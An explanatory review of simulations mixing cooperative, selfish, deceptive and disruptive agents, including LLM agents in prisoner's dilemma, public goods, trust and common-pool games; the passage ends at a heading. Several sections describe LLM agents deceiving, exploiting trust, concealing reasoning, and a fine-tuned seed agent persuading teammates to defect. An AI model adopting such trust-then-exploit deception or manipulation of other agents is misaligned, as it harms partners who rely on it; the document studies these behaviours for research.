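# Mixed populations of cooperative, self-interested, deceptive and disruptive agents in simulations of cooperation and trust

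## How a mixed population is built and measured

A mixed population is a group of simulated agents that behave in different ways. Some help the others, some look after their own earnings, some win trust in order to abuse it, and a few do damage without gaining anything. Researchers mix them to see how much cooperation survives when some agents exploit it, and at what point it breaks down. The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists founded in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. Designers of online reputation systems adopted it later, and in the last few years researchers have applied it to groups of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each LLM receives a description of a game and returns a move. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on the validity of simulated LLM societies, lists 104 simulations of strategic interaction and social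 dilemmas, of which 29 deal with cooperation, reciprocity and trust.

In a simple example, a hundred agents meet in random pairs and play ten rounds with each partner. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects, which means taking an advantage at the partner's expense. Twenty agents always cooperate, 25 copiers cooperate in the first round and then repeat their partner's previous move, and 55 always defect. Agents that share a rule of behaviour, a goal or an instruction form a type. The population's composition is the set of types present and the share of each, here 20, 25 and 55 per cent. Whether the copiers or the defectors earn more depends on these shares as much as on the payoffs.

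Experimenters who use LLM agents usually have to create the mixture deliberately, because copies of one model tend to act alike. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92 to 100 per cent of the agents from each of three model families fell into a single cooperative type. By contrast, roughly 30 per cent of people in comparable human samples are free riders, who take the common benefit and give nothing.

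### Four kinds of agent

Cooperative agents come in two kinds, and which kind a study uses can greatly affect its results. Unconditional cooperators cooperate whatever the others do, while reciprocators cooperate with those that cooperate and stop cooperating with those that don't. The standard reciprocator is tit-for-tat, the rule followed by the twenty-five copiers above, which became famous when it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980.

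A self-interested agent chooses whichever action brings it the highest payoff, whether or not that action is cooperative. Many models use an agent that always defects as a convenient stand-in, but constant defection often earns a low payoff.

The deceptive kind is the trust-then-exploit agent, which cooperates until others trust it and then defects for gain. *Fig* (2026), a tool for drawing out particular behaviours from groups of agents, defines betrayal in a way that fits this kind well. An act counts as betrayal only if it violates an established cooperative arrangement, commitment or expectation and brings a strategic advantage by doing so. A constant defector fails the first condition because nobody had reason to expect it to cooperate. *Fig* treats deception as a separate category, which requires an agent to keep up a false belief over several turns or rounds, so an agent can betray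 a partner without lying.

A disruptive agent harms others or the system without seeking a payoff for itself. Engineers of distributed computer systems call such agents Byzantine, as opposed to altruistic or rational. A fine or a loss of earnings can deter a self-interested agent but gives a disruptive one no reason to stop.

Experimenters have three ways of giving an agent its type. The most exact is to write a rule for its behavior. In the textbook chapter *Evolution of cooperation*, an agent is a string of seven letters, each C for cooperate or D for defect. There is one letter for each possible record of the partner's last two moves, including the empty and one-move records at the start. Seven Cs make an unconditional cooperator, seven Ds make a constant defector, and CCDCDCD is tit-for-tat. A rule can also define a disruptive agent. *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination*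 (2025) simulates a network of 20 agents for 500 steps, and a quarter of them make random updates between steps 150 and 350. The paper calls these agents malicious, although their updates are random rather than intended to do harm.

The second way is to give an agent a goal without telling it how to act. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) has LLMs play a collective-risk dilemma, a group game in which everyone risks a loss if joint contributions fall short. One version of the instructions tells the model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". How the model pursues that goal depends on how well it understands the game.

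The third way is to instruct agents how to behave. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives every agent in its fishery the same goal, to optimise its income over many months. One added instruction asks for honesty and explicit reasoning, while the alternative begins "Feel free to conceal some of your reasoning". Because the second instruction permits concealment without requiring it, an agent that never conceals its reasoning still counts as deceptive in the design. The type the experimenter assigns can therefore differ from the type an observer would infer from the agent's conduct.

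### Three games and their payoffs

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons as natural starting points for simulating failures of cooperation. Both are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R; if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game requires T > R > P > S. Repeated play also requires 2R > T + S, so that players who take turns exploiting each other score less than players who always cooperate. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whether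 the partner cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

Repetition changes what a self-interested agent should do, and the behaviour of the four kinds begins to overlap. Suppose a payoff-maximiser meets a tit-for-tat player for exactly ten rounds and knows it. Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 nine times, 14 in all. Cooperating throughout earns 30. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when the partner can no longer retaliate, which earns 32. The agent looks like a reciprocator for nine rounds, then behaves exactly like a trust-then-exploit agent in the tenth. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* gives the standard treatment of games that end at random instead. Each round is followed by another with probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten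 if δ is 0.9. There is then no known last round to exploit, and the same agent earns most against tit-for-tat by never defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, it would defect from the start. A payoff-maximiser's conduct, unlike a constant defector's, therefore depends partly on the composition of the population around it.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests whether an agent with a selfish goal actually maximises its own payoff. A model plays with five partners that follow a script, and the experimenters find its best possible play by enumerating every sequence of its own ten moves. They can then compare the model's actual play with the best possible one.

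The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment E and contributes an amount c. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing, so player i ends up with E − cᵢ + m(Σc)/N. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for the social behaviour of LLM agents, uses five players, an endowment of 10, a multiplier of 1.6 and ten rounds. Each player ends a round with 16 if everyone contributes everything and 10 if nobody contributes. A single free rider among four full contributors ends with 22.8, while the four get 12.8 each. Each unit contributed returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.32 to the contributor, and the dilemma exists whenever m is between 1 and N.

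Here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player cannot stop cooperating with just one defector. A reciprocator that contributes less because of a single free rider also reduces the payoffs of the three members who contributed.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) describes the usual form of the trust game. A trustor holds 10 dollars and sends any part s of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that sum, and the trustee then returns any amount r. The trustor ends with 10 − s + r and the trustee with 3s − r. If the trustor sends everything and the trustee returns half, each has 15 dollars. If the trustee keeps everything, it has 30 and the trustor has nothing. A trustee that plays once and cares only about its payoff returns nothing, and a trustor that foresees this sends nothing, which leaves the pair with 10 dollars between them instead of 30. In the paper's multi-round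 games, an LLM plays the trustor and the trustee follows one of several fixed archetypes, so any change in the trustor's behaviour is a reaction to a type that the experimenters control.

### Who meets whom, and which types grow

Under random matching, every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so the chance of meeting a given type equals that type's share of the population. On a network, agents meet only their neighbours. *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population* (1997) scatters tit-for-tat players and constant defectors over a grid, where each plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the players next to it. Neighbouring tit-for-tat players therefore meet regularly even if their type is rare overall. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) places 20 LLM agents on a random network with an average of five neighbours each. In simulations of up to 80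 agents, deCurto and deZarza (2026) found that the shape of the network affected both how much agents cooperated and how evenly the benefits were shared.

Researchers also have to decide whether each type's share of the population can change. In a fixed composition, the experimenter sets the shares and can raise one type's share step by step to observe the effect. In an evolving composition, types that earn more become more common because successful agents reproduce or others imitate them. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* separates the calculation of payoffs when a given pair of strategies meets from the calculation of how those payoffs change the shares.

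The commonest form of the second calculation is the replicator equation. In words: a type's share grows at a rate equal to the difference between its own average payoff and the average of the whole population. In symbols,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, and all the shares sum to 1. *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* gives the payoff of type i as fᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ and the population's average payoff as f̄ = xAx, where A is the table of payoffs between types. A type that earns the average keeps its share. A type that is absent at the start stays absent unless the modeller adds mutation.

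The equation treats the population as infinitely large. For a small population, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses imitation instead. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with another agent's and copies that agent with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔf)), where Δf is the other agent's payoff minus its own and β is 1 per unit of payoff. An agent copies one that earns one unit more about 73 per cent of the time and one that earns one unit less about 27 per cent of the time, so a lower-earning type can spread by chance. Population size also affects relative payoffs. With six agents, the whole population sits at a single table and every member faces the same risk of loss, so whoever contributes least earns the most on average. With thirty, a type's payoff averages over many tables, and an agent whose contribution saves its own table can gain relative to agents at other tables.

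The competing types can also come from prompts. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Willis and colleagues gave LLM agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions and applied evolutionary game theory to the results. Which disposition did well depended partly on the underlying model. Some designs combine the two kinds of composition. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model in which an adapting population interacts with agents that have preset probabilities of cooperating. When the preset agents seemed cooperative enough, the adapting ones cooperated less.

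### What researchers measure

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, each choice is either to cooperate or to defect, but in games with graded contributions, researchers must decide how much counts as cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of LLM agents in hierarchies, counts every round in which an agent contributes more than zero. By that standard, five players who each contributed one unit out of ten in the *M3-BENCH* game would have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent, though each would finish with 10.6 units, only slightly more than the 10 they would keep by giving nothing. *M3-BENCH* records the average contribution, the rate of free riding, and how much contributions respond to those of others. The last measure distinguishes reciprocators from unconditional cooperators.

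Total payoff measures how much the group produced but not who received it. A free rider among four full contributors lowers the group's total only from 80 to 74 but earns 10 more than each of the others.

When agents draw on a common stock, studies usually measure whether the stock survives. One *M3-BENCH* task starts with 40 units of a resource that can grow to at most 60, at a rate that slows as the stock nears its limit. At 40 it regrows by 4 units a round, so a joint harvest of 4 leaves it unchanged. Regrowth never exceeds 4.5 units a round, and any steady harvest above that eventually empties the stock. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), groups made up only of cooperative LLM agents sustained their resource for all 12 rounds without overuse, whereas uncooperative behaviour could deplete it within one to seven rounds. In the fishery with the honest and deceptive instructions, the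 remaining fish multiply each month by a random factor between 1 and 3. The same catch may therefore be harmless in one run and cause a collapse in another, so a single collapse is weak evidence about the types of agent in the group.

Accuracy of trust measures whether agents believe the right partners. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulates a city in which hostile "red" agents try to steer "blue" ones to particular billboards, while blue agents also advise one another. Gullibility is the share of red suggestions that blue agents follow, and resistance is the share they don't. Trust efficacy is the share of helpful blue suggestions that they follow, and over-refusal is the share they don't. Resistance and trust efficacy need to be read together, because an agent that believes no one scores perfectly on the first and one that believes everyone scores perfectly on the second. A single overall accuracy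 figure would also be misleading, because it depends on the mix of agents. If one message in ten comes from a deceiver, an agent that trusts everyone is right 90 per cent of the time without detecting any deception. *The Traitors*, in which a minority of LLM agents misleads a faithful majority, therefore measures the success of deception separately from the quality of the group's inferences.

### A worked threshold

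Models of repeated games traditionally start with three rules: always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* cites earlier work on these rules by Imhof and colleagues. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten rounds per meeting, the player named on the left earns the following totals.

| | against tit-for-tat | against constant defector | against unconditional cooperator |
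|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Constant defector | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 0 | 30 |

In a large population of only reciprocators and defectors, matched at random, a reciprocator earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and a defector earns 14x + 10(1 − x), where x is the share of reciprocators. The difference is 17x − 1, so reciprocators earn more when their share exceeds 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. This threshold is low because a reciprocator earns only 1 point less than a defector would when it meets a defector, but 16 points more when it meets another reciprocator. Under the replicator equation, reciprocators take over if their initial share is above the threshold and die out if it is below.

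Suppose unconditional cooperators make up 20 per cent of the population. A reciprocator earns 30 points from each meeting with one, and a defector earns 50. If x is the reciprocators' share of the population, their average becomes 21x + 13.2 and the defectors' becomes 4x + 18. The threshold at which the two averages are equal rises to x = 4.8/17, about 28 per cent. For any share y of unconditional cooperators, the threshold is (1 + 19y)/17. Once y passes four ninths, even a lone defector among unconditional cooperators and reciprocators earns more than the reciprocators do.

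Changing the mix of agents can improve some of the usual measures while worsening others. In a population of 20 per cent reciprocators and 80 per cent defectors, reciprocators score 13.2 points and defectors 10.8, and the population average is 11.3. Replacing a quarter of the defectors with unconditional cooperators increases cooperation and raises the average by about half, to 17.2, but defectors then outscore reciprocators by 18.8 to 17.4.

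The calculations so far keep each type's share fixed. The hundred agents described at the outset include 25 reciprocators, fewer than the 28 per cent needed to out-earn the defectors, so the defectors earn 19.0 and the reciprocators 18.5. The unconditional cooperators earn only 13.5. If each type's share is instead multiplied every generation by its payoff divided by the population average, the unconditional cooperators shrink from 20 to about 15 per cent after one generation. This lowers the threshold to 23 per cent, and the reciprocators, at 26, are already above it. The defectors grow for two more generations, to about 61 per cent, then decline until none remain, because there are too few unconditional cooperators left to exploit. Under this rule, even ten reciprocators would have been enough to eliminate the defectors in a population that began with twenty unconditional cooperators and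 seventy defectors.

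## Adding agents that always cooperate

Adding unconditional cooperators to a population automatically raises its cooperation rate, because the newcomers themselves cooperate. Recent simulations have produced conflicting results on whether the other agents cooperate more in response.

### Three policies in a public goods game

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, tested the idea with 1,024 simulated players. Each player is defined only by its probability of contributing, which starts at 0.5. Each takes a turn as the central member of a group of five and either contributes one unit or keeps it. The multiplier, r, varies by condition. Players with higher scores leave more descendants, and a mutation occasionally replaces an inherited probability with a random one. Each condition had 100 independent runs of 10,000 generations.

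AI agents replace anywhere from none to all four of the central player's neighbours. They follow a fixed policy and leave no descendants, so the makeup of the player population evolves while the share of AI agents stays at the level the experimenters set.

Under one policy, the AI agents always contributed. Players evolved to contribute only once r reached about 5, the size of the group, whatever the share of AI agents. The same was true with no AI agents. Total cooperation rose only in proportion to the number of AI agents.

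The reason is that defecting saves a player the same amount however many neighbours contribute. With r = 3, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every member, including the giver, so defecting saves 0.4. If no neighbour contributes, a contributor ends with −0.4 and a defector with 0. If all four contribute, a contributor ends with 2.0 and a defector with 2.4. Unconditional cooperators therefore raise everyone's payoff equally, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma they could give defectors the advantage.

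A different policy lets each player control the AI agents around it through a second inherited probability. As soon as there were any AI agents, this probability evolved towards full cooperation, because at r = 3 each contributing agent adds 0.6 to the central player's payoff without the player giving anything up. The players' own threshold stayed at 5. They exploited the agents, but they defected under the same conditions as players who had none. The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* therefore overstates the result when it reports that this policy "backfired".

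Only the third policy, mimicry, changed what the players did. Here an AI agent copies the central player's choice. Suppose that r is 3 and one of the four neighbours is a mimic. A player who contributes now receives 0.6 from its own unit and another 0.6 from the mimic's, so it gets back 1.2 for a cost of 1. If a share ρ of the k neighbours are mimics, one decision to contribute puts 1 + ρk units into the pot on average, and contributing pays when

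r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

For a group of five, the threshold falls from 5 without mimics to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are mimics and to 1.67 when half are. At r = 3, having one sixth of the neighbours be mimics is enough to meet the threshold. The simulations matched the formula.

This result relies on the generous assumption that every mimic in the group copies the central player, without error and in the same round. If instead a single mimic were grouped with four players and copied one of them at random, contributing would return 0.6 plus a quarter of 0.6, or 0.75. That is still less than the 1 contributed, and the threshold would be 4. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents would observe players imperfectly, but they do not discuss a mimic with several players to choose from.

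A more basic limit is that players in this model cannot see or respond to what their neighbours do, so none of them can reciprocate. The simulation therefore shows that constant cooperators leave the incentive to defect unchanged, but it cannot show whether their example would influence anyone. The university's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes AI agents that "override natural human greed", but the simulation had no human participants.

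### How many bots to put on a network

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies how many bots a social network needs. Its main example is the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its neighbour a benefit b. Each normal individual has k neighbours and occasionally copies the strategy of one of them, usually one with a high payoff. The bots are placed at random on the network and never change their strategy. In the basic model nobody copies them, so they affect the others only through payoffs.

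Without bots, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run only if b/c exceeds k. Fu and colleagues try two ways of rescuing cooperation when it doesn't. Bots that resemble tit-for-tat players give a cooperator b − c and a defector nothing. Neutral bots give nothing to anyone. The minimum share of bots is

- (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1) for tit-for-tat-like bots
- (kc/b − 1)/[(c/b)(k − 1)] for neutral bots.

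With four neighbours and a benefit 3.5 times the cost, the first formula gives about 5 per cent and the second about 17 per cent.

An inert bot helps cooperation because a cooperator loses nothing on a link to it and has fewer links through which defectors can exploit it. Clusters of cooperators then survive more easily. But too many bots separate the normal individuals from one another, so cooperation can no longer spread by copying. In simulations with 800 nodes, cooperation peaked when bots filled 40 to 50 per cent of the network. The paper's approximate formula gives a peak cooperation level of about 56 per cent with neutral bots and 78 per cent with tit-for-tat-like ones.

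The same general formula also applies to bots that always cooperate. A cooperator next to such a bot receives b − c, and a defector receives b. With these payoffs, the terms in the donation-game formula that could reverse the direction of selection cancel, so cooperation again needs b/c > k. Adding more of these bots weakens selection, which brings cooperation closer to 50 per cent but never above it. Surprisingly, bots that do nothing are more useful here. The network model and the public goods model thus give the same result for unconditional cooperators, although only the network model has spatial structure.

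This calculation holds only while nobody imitates the bots. Fu and colleagues also consider versions where normal individuals can copy the bots, so a cooperative bot serves as a role model as well as a source of payoffs. In another extension, LLMs control the bots, and one of the policies is to always cooperate. The number of bots needed in that extension depends on how strictly the bots police their neighbours.

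Bots can also change who interacts with whom among human players. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) reports an experiment in which 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent and did better than bots playing tit-for-tat.

### Seed agents that argue

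Unlike any of these bots, LLM agents can argue for cooperating. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) claim in *You Only Align Once* that a single well-trained agent can spread cooperation this way. They use the Red-Black Game, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, the members of each team speak in turn and then decide by majority vote whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Later rounds carry multipliers of up to ten, which increase the temptation to defect.

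To produce the "seed" agent, the researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write arguments for cooperation in 10,000 games. They threw out examples that reasoned from retaliation, because the seed was supposed to keep cooperating even after the other team had exploited it. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on the remaining examples. The seed is therefore close to an unconditional cooperator, but it can also persuade.

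In scenarios not covered in training, teams of five unmodified agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one agent with a seed raised this to 62.2 per cent, and a team of five seeds reached 95.6 per cent.

Some of the first increase may come from the seed's own vote. If unmodified agents voted independently, a team rate of 24.8 per cent would mean each voted to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time. If one of the five then always voted to cooperate and the other four voted as before, the team would cooperate in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would account for 20 of the 37 points of the increase. Teammates hear each other before they vote, so their votes are not independent and the seed's vote could well contribute less. Still, a control agent fine-tuned on general reasoning, with no training in cooperation, also raised the rate to 41 per cent when it replaced one member.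 Adding more such agents brought no further gain.

The evidence of persuasion is better in larger teams. In teams of 15, one seed raised cooperation from 52 to 100 per cent in a scenario about a trade war and from 60 to 98 per cent in one about sharing computer chips. If agents voted independently, as assumed above, the extra vote would add only about ten points. The effect was less consistent in small teams. One seed among five raised cooperation from 38 to 80 per cent in the chips scenario but only from 32 to 36 per cent in the trade war. Each figure comes from five runs.

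Hsing and colleagues also tested whether the arguments mattered by letting the seeds announce their vote but not explain it. Reported cooperation with one seed fell from 62 to 38 per cent, and with three or four seeds it was exactly 50 per cent. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the rules, because three cooperative votes are a majority of five, so a team with three seeds should cooperate in almost every round even if nobody speaks. The paper also reports a combined payoff of zero. Both figures would result if one team always cooperated, the other always defected, and the cooperation rate were averaged over both teams. If that is what happened, the silent and speaking conditions are not comparable, and the test doesn't establish that the seeds influence their teams through argument.

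Another experiment also supports the persuasion account. The researchers trained a seed to argue for defection rather than cooperation and placed it among unmodified agents of a different model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cooperation dropped from 62 to 13 per cent. A single vote in a team of five could hardly cause so large a drop, so the seed probably changed how the others voted.

### The same seeds in Sugarscape

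The best-known figures in the paper come from Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and starve if they run out of either. Each agent uses up one of the two goods faster than the other, so it needs to trade. Agents negotiate in pairs and can break a deal after making it. The seed model, which had no training in this game, completed 91.5 per cent of its trades, against 21.6 per cent for the unmodified model. However, each model was tested in a population made up only of its own agents, so cooperation could not have spread from a few agents to the rest.

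In separate runs, the researchers mixed trained agents that had altruistic starting beliefs with unmodified agents that had neutral ones, and measured the percentage of successful trades.

| Share of trained agents | Trained with neutral | Neutral with neutral | Neutral with neutral, ticks 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 76.1 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

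Neutral agents benefited from the presence of trained agents. If agents met at random and one in five were trained, a neutral agent's overall success rate would rise from about 35 per cent to 44 per cent, simply because one partner in five would be more reliable. But the neutral agents did not trade any better with one another. Hintze and Adami found the same pattern with AI agents that always contribute. Total cooperation rose in proportion to the number of cooperators added, and the other agents did not change.

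At 50 per cent, the neutral agents began to trade better among themselves late in the run. Hsing and colleagues attribute this threshold to how the agents communicate. In the team game, one speech reaches every teammate before the vote. In Sugarscape, an agent learns about others one meeting at a time, and several early refusals can make it distrustful before it has met enough reliable partners. This explanation is plausible, but the late figures cover only surviving agents, and three quarters of the all-neutral population starved. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect which agents survived. The trained agents also differed from the neutral ones in both starting beliefs and training, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two mattered.

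### A lone forgiver

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more cooperative LLM agent that can influence the others only through its moves. Three agents play a public goods game for up to 500 rounds. Each has one point per round, and the multiplier is 1.5, so a contributed point returns half a point to the giver. One agent, called a forgiver, sees only the last two rounds, while the other two, called grudge-holders, see the last 80. The forgiver forgets old defections, but it is not an unconditional cooperator because nothing obliges it to contribute.

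With GPT-OSS-20B, the forgiver's cooperation rate was 33 percentage points higher than that of its partners, who did not follow its lead. The same model contributes in 43.5 per cent of rounds when all three agents are forgivers, with a short memory, and in 5.2 per cent when all are grudge-holders, with a long one, a difference of 38 points. The gap within the mixed group is nearly as large, roughly as one would expect if each agent's behaviour depended on its own memory and hardly at all on its partners. Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading from the grudge-holders to the rest, and they point out that the group's payoff falls as grudge-holders replace forgivers. But the payoff would fall even if distrust did not spread, because grudge-holders contribute less.

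The model's written reasoning suggests why one forgiver isn't enough. In one game where it could see 20 past rounds, GPT-OSS-20B resolved to contribute only if both opponents contributed together. If two agents follow that rule, a single forgiver can never get them to contribute, because each sees only one contributor and waits for a second.

Long-memory agents can still respond to cooperation. In a two-player trust game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. In a three-player game, a single forgiving agent makes only a third of the recorded moves, and many of the others are defections by the grudge-holding agents.

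### Why the results differ

The studies reach different results largely because they model the other agents' responses differently. In the two evolutionary models, a type spreads when it earns more, so an added agent matters only if it changes the difference between what cooperators and defectors earn. Mimics and tit-for-tat-like bots change it by treating cooperators and defectors differently. Agents that always cooperate treat both the same, so adding more of them does not change that difference.

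The behavior of LLM agents is not tied to payoffs in this way. Unlike the players in the Michigan State simulations, they act on their understanding of instructions, which a teammate can change. In the abstract version of the Red-Black Game, the goal in the instructions is the "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS possible", with no indication of whether the total is for one team or both. Agents should defect if it is for their own team and cooperate if it is for both. A seed that argues for the common good can therefore win the vote by persuading its teammates that the total covers both teams, without making cooperation any more profitable for their own.

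It also matters how many agents a seed can reach at once. In the team game, a seed addresses everyone who is about to vote. In Sugarscape, it deals with one partner at a time, and the lone forgiver cannot speak at all.

The closest comparison with the Michigan State result is a smaller test in which Hsing and colleagues placed their seeds in a public goods game, which has no majority vote. They measured only the unmodified agents' contributions, which rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The first seed accounted for about half of the increase. The seeds changed how the other agents behaved, whereas constant cooperators had not changed the evolving players' behavior in the same kind of game.

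## Language-model agents told to seek individual gain or collective benefit

Most people who use an LLM agent will tell it what they want rather than train it to cooperate, the way Hsing and colleagues trained their seeds. If it does badly, they may copy someone whose agent does better. Two studies led by Richard Willis of King's College London simulate this process by putting agents with different instructions into one population and letting the instructions of the higher-earning agents spread.

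### Strategies written in advance

LLMs that choose one move at a time often play repeated games badly, and can even fail to detect that an opponent is copying them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, therefore had LLMs write a complete strategy instead. The model receives the rules of the prisoner's dilemma and a disposition (aggressive, cooperative or neutral), and describes a strategy in plain language. ChatGPT-4o then turns the description into a Python program that reads the history of the game and returns a move.

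The researchers collected 25 strategies per disposition from each of two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for each of three styles of request. For every match of 1,000 rounds, an agent picks at random one of the 25 strategies for its disposition. With ChatGPT-4o and the most direct request, agents of each disposition earned the following points per round against the opponents listed on the left.

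| Opponent | Aggressive type earns | Cooperative type earns | Neutral type earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The cooperative and neutral types are almost the same. Both usually cooperate at first and then play something close to tit-for-tat, so they reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally.

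Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations, to see which type would spread. Twelve agents all play one another. A copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then replaces another chosen at random, and this repeats until only one type is left. If all types earned the same, each would take over with a probability equal to its initial share.

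When populations started with four agents of each type, the aggressive type took over in 14 of 100 runs, well below its initial share of a third. When they started with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, it took over in 66, almost exactly its initial share, because aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents all average 1.94 points a round over their eleven opponents in that population. Two thirds is therefore the threshold at which aggressive agents score as well as the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote weaker aggressive strategies. In the same mixture they averaged about 1.51 points, compared with 1.84 for the cooperative ones, and they took over in only 36 runs.

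Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. When the population started with equal shares of each type, the aggressive type took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the request. It took over in 52 to 77 per cent when two thirds of the agents were aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped by mistake, which makes it harder to tell an exploiter from a partner who made an error. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of 75 strategies per model and request, so the extra runs make these percentages precise only for those strategies.

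### From pairs to groups of 256

Tit-for-tat works in a two-player game because a player can punish a partner who defects. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to games in which players cannot single out a defector to punish. Each program receives the number of other players who cooperated in earlier rounds but not their identities, and the agents cannot communicate.

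They also replaced the three dispositions with two, "selfish" and "collective". Each model received the rules and a request to design a selfish or collective strategy for a tournament against programs from other AI systems. The requests for each disposition were split evenly among four near-synonyms, such as "opportunistic" for selfish or "altruistic" for collective, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The model described its strategy and then translated it into code itself. The researchers discarded code that didn't run but kept code that played badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per disposition for each of three games, 9,216 in all.

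Every game lasts 20 rounds, and an agent either cooperates or defects in each:

- In the public goods game, a cooperator gives up one unit, which is doubled and shared among everyone.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, a cooperator also gives up one unit, and everyone receives two units if at least half the group cooperates.
- In the common-pool game, a cooperator takes a modest harvest from a shared stock and a defector takes twice as much.

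The stock refills completely if every agent takes the smaller harvest and vanishes after one round if none does. Under the paper's growth formula, it can last only if more than two thirds of the group take the smaller harvest. A group of four can therefore sustain the stock, at about 44 per cent of its capacity, if only one agent always takes the larger harvest, but two such agents almost empty it.

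Willis and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from the lowest total payoff the group could have earned (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent). In the public goods game, this equals the share of moves that are cooperative. In the collective-risk dilemma, the worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, because all the contributions are then wasted, so universal defection in a group of 64 still scores 24 per cent.

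The researchers varied the mix of one model's selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, drawing 200 random groups for each mix. Gemini's groups were the most robust as the selfish share grew, particularly in the public goods game, probably because its selfish strategies were far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round. In the collective-risk dilemma with 64 players, groups with a selfish majority never reached the threshold, whichever model had written the strategies.

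The paper's sample code shows how first moves can decide the outcome. GPT-5.4 Mini's most typical collective strategy for the public goods game cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. The most typical selfish strategy defects for the first two rounds. It then cooperates if at least half of the other players cooperated in each of the last two rounds and the number cooperating isn't falling. It defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated, and it always defects in the last round.

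In a hypothetical group of two collective and two selfish agents, the collective agents sustain each other's cooperation, the selfish ones join them in round three, and 74 of the 80 moves are cooperative. If a selfish agent replaces one of the collective agents, the remaining collective agent cooperates once, then stops because no other agent has cooperated. The other 79 moves are all defections, and welfare drops from 92.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. In a group of 64, the same collapse occurs when the number of collective agents falls from 32 to 31. Real groups drawn from 512 different strategies should show a more gradual decline, but the example shows that a selfish agent can do damage beyond its own defections by leaving too few cooperators for the others to continue cooperating.

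### When users copy one another

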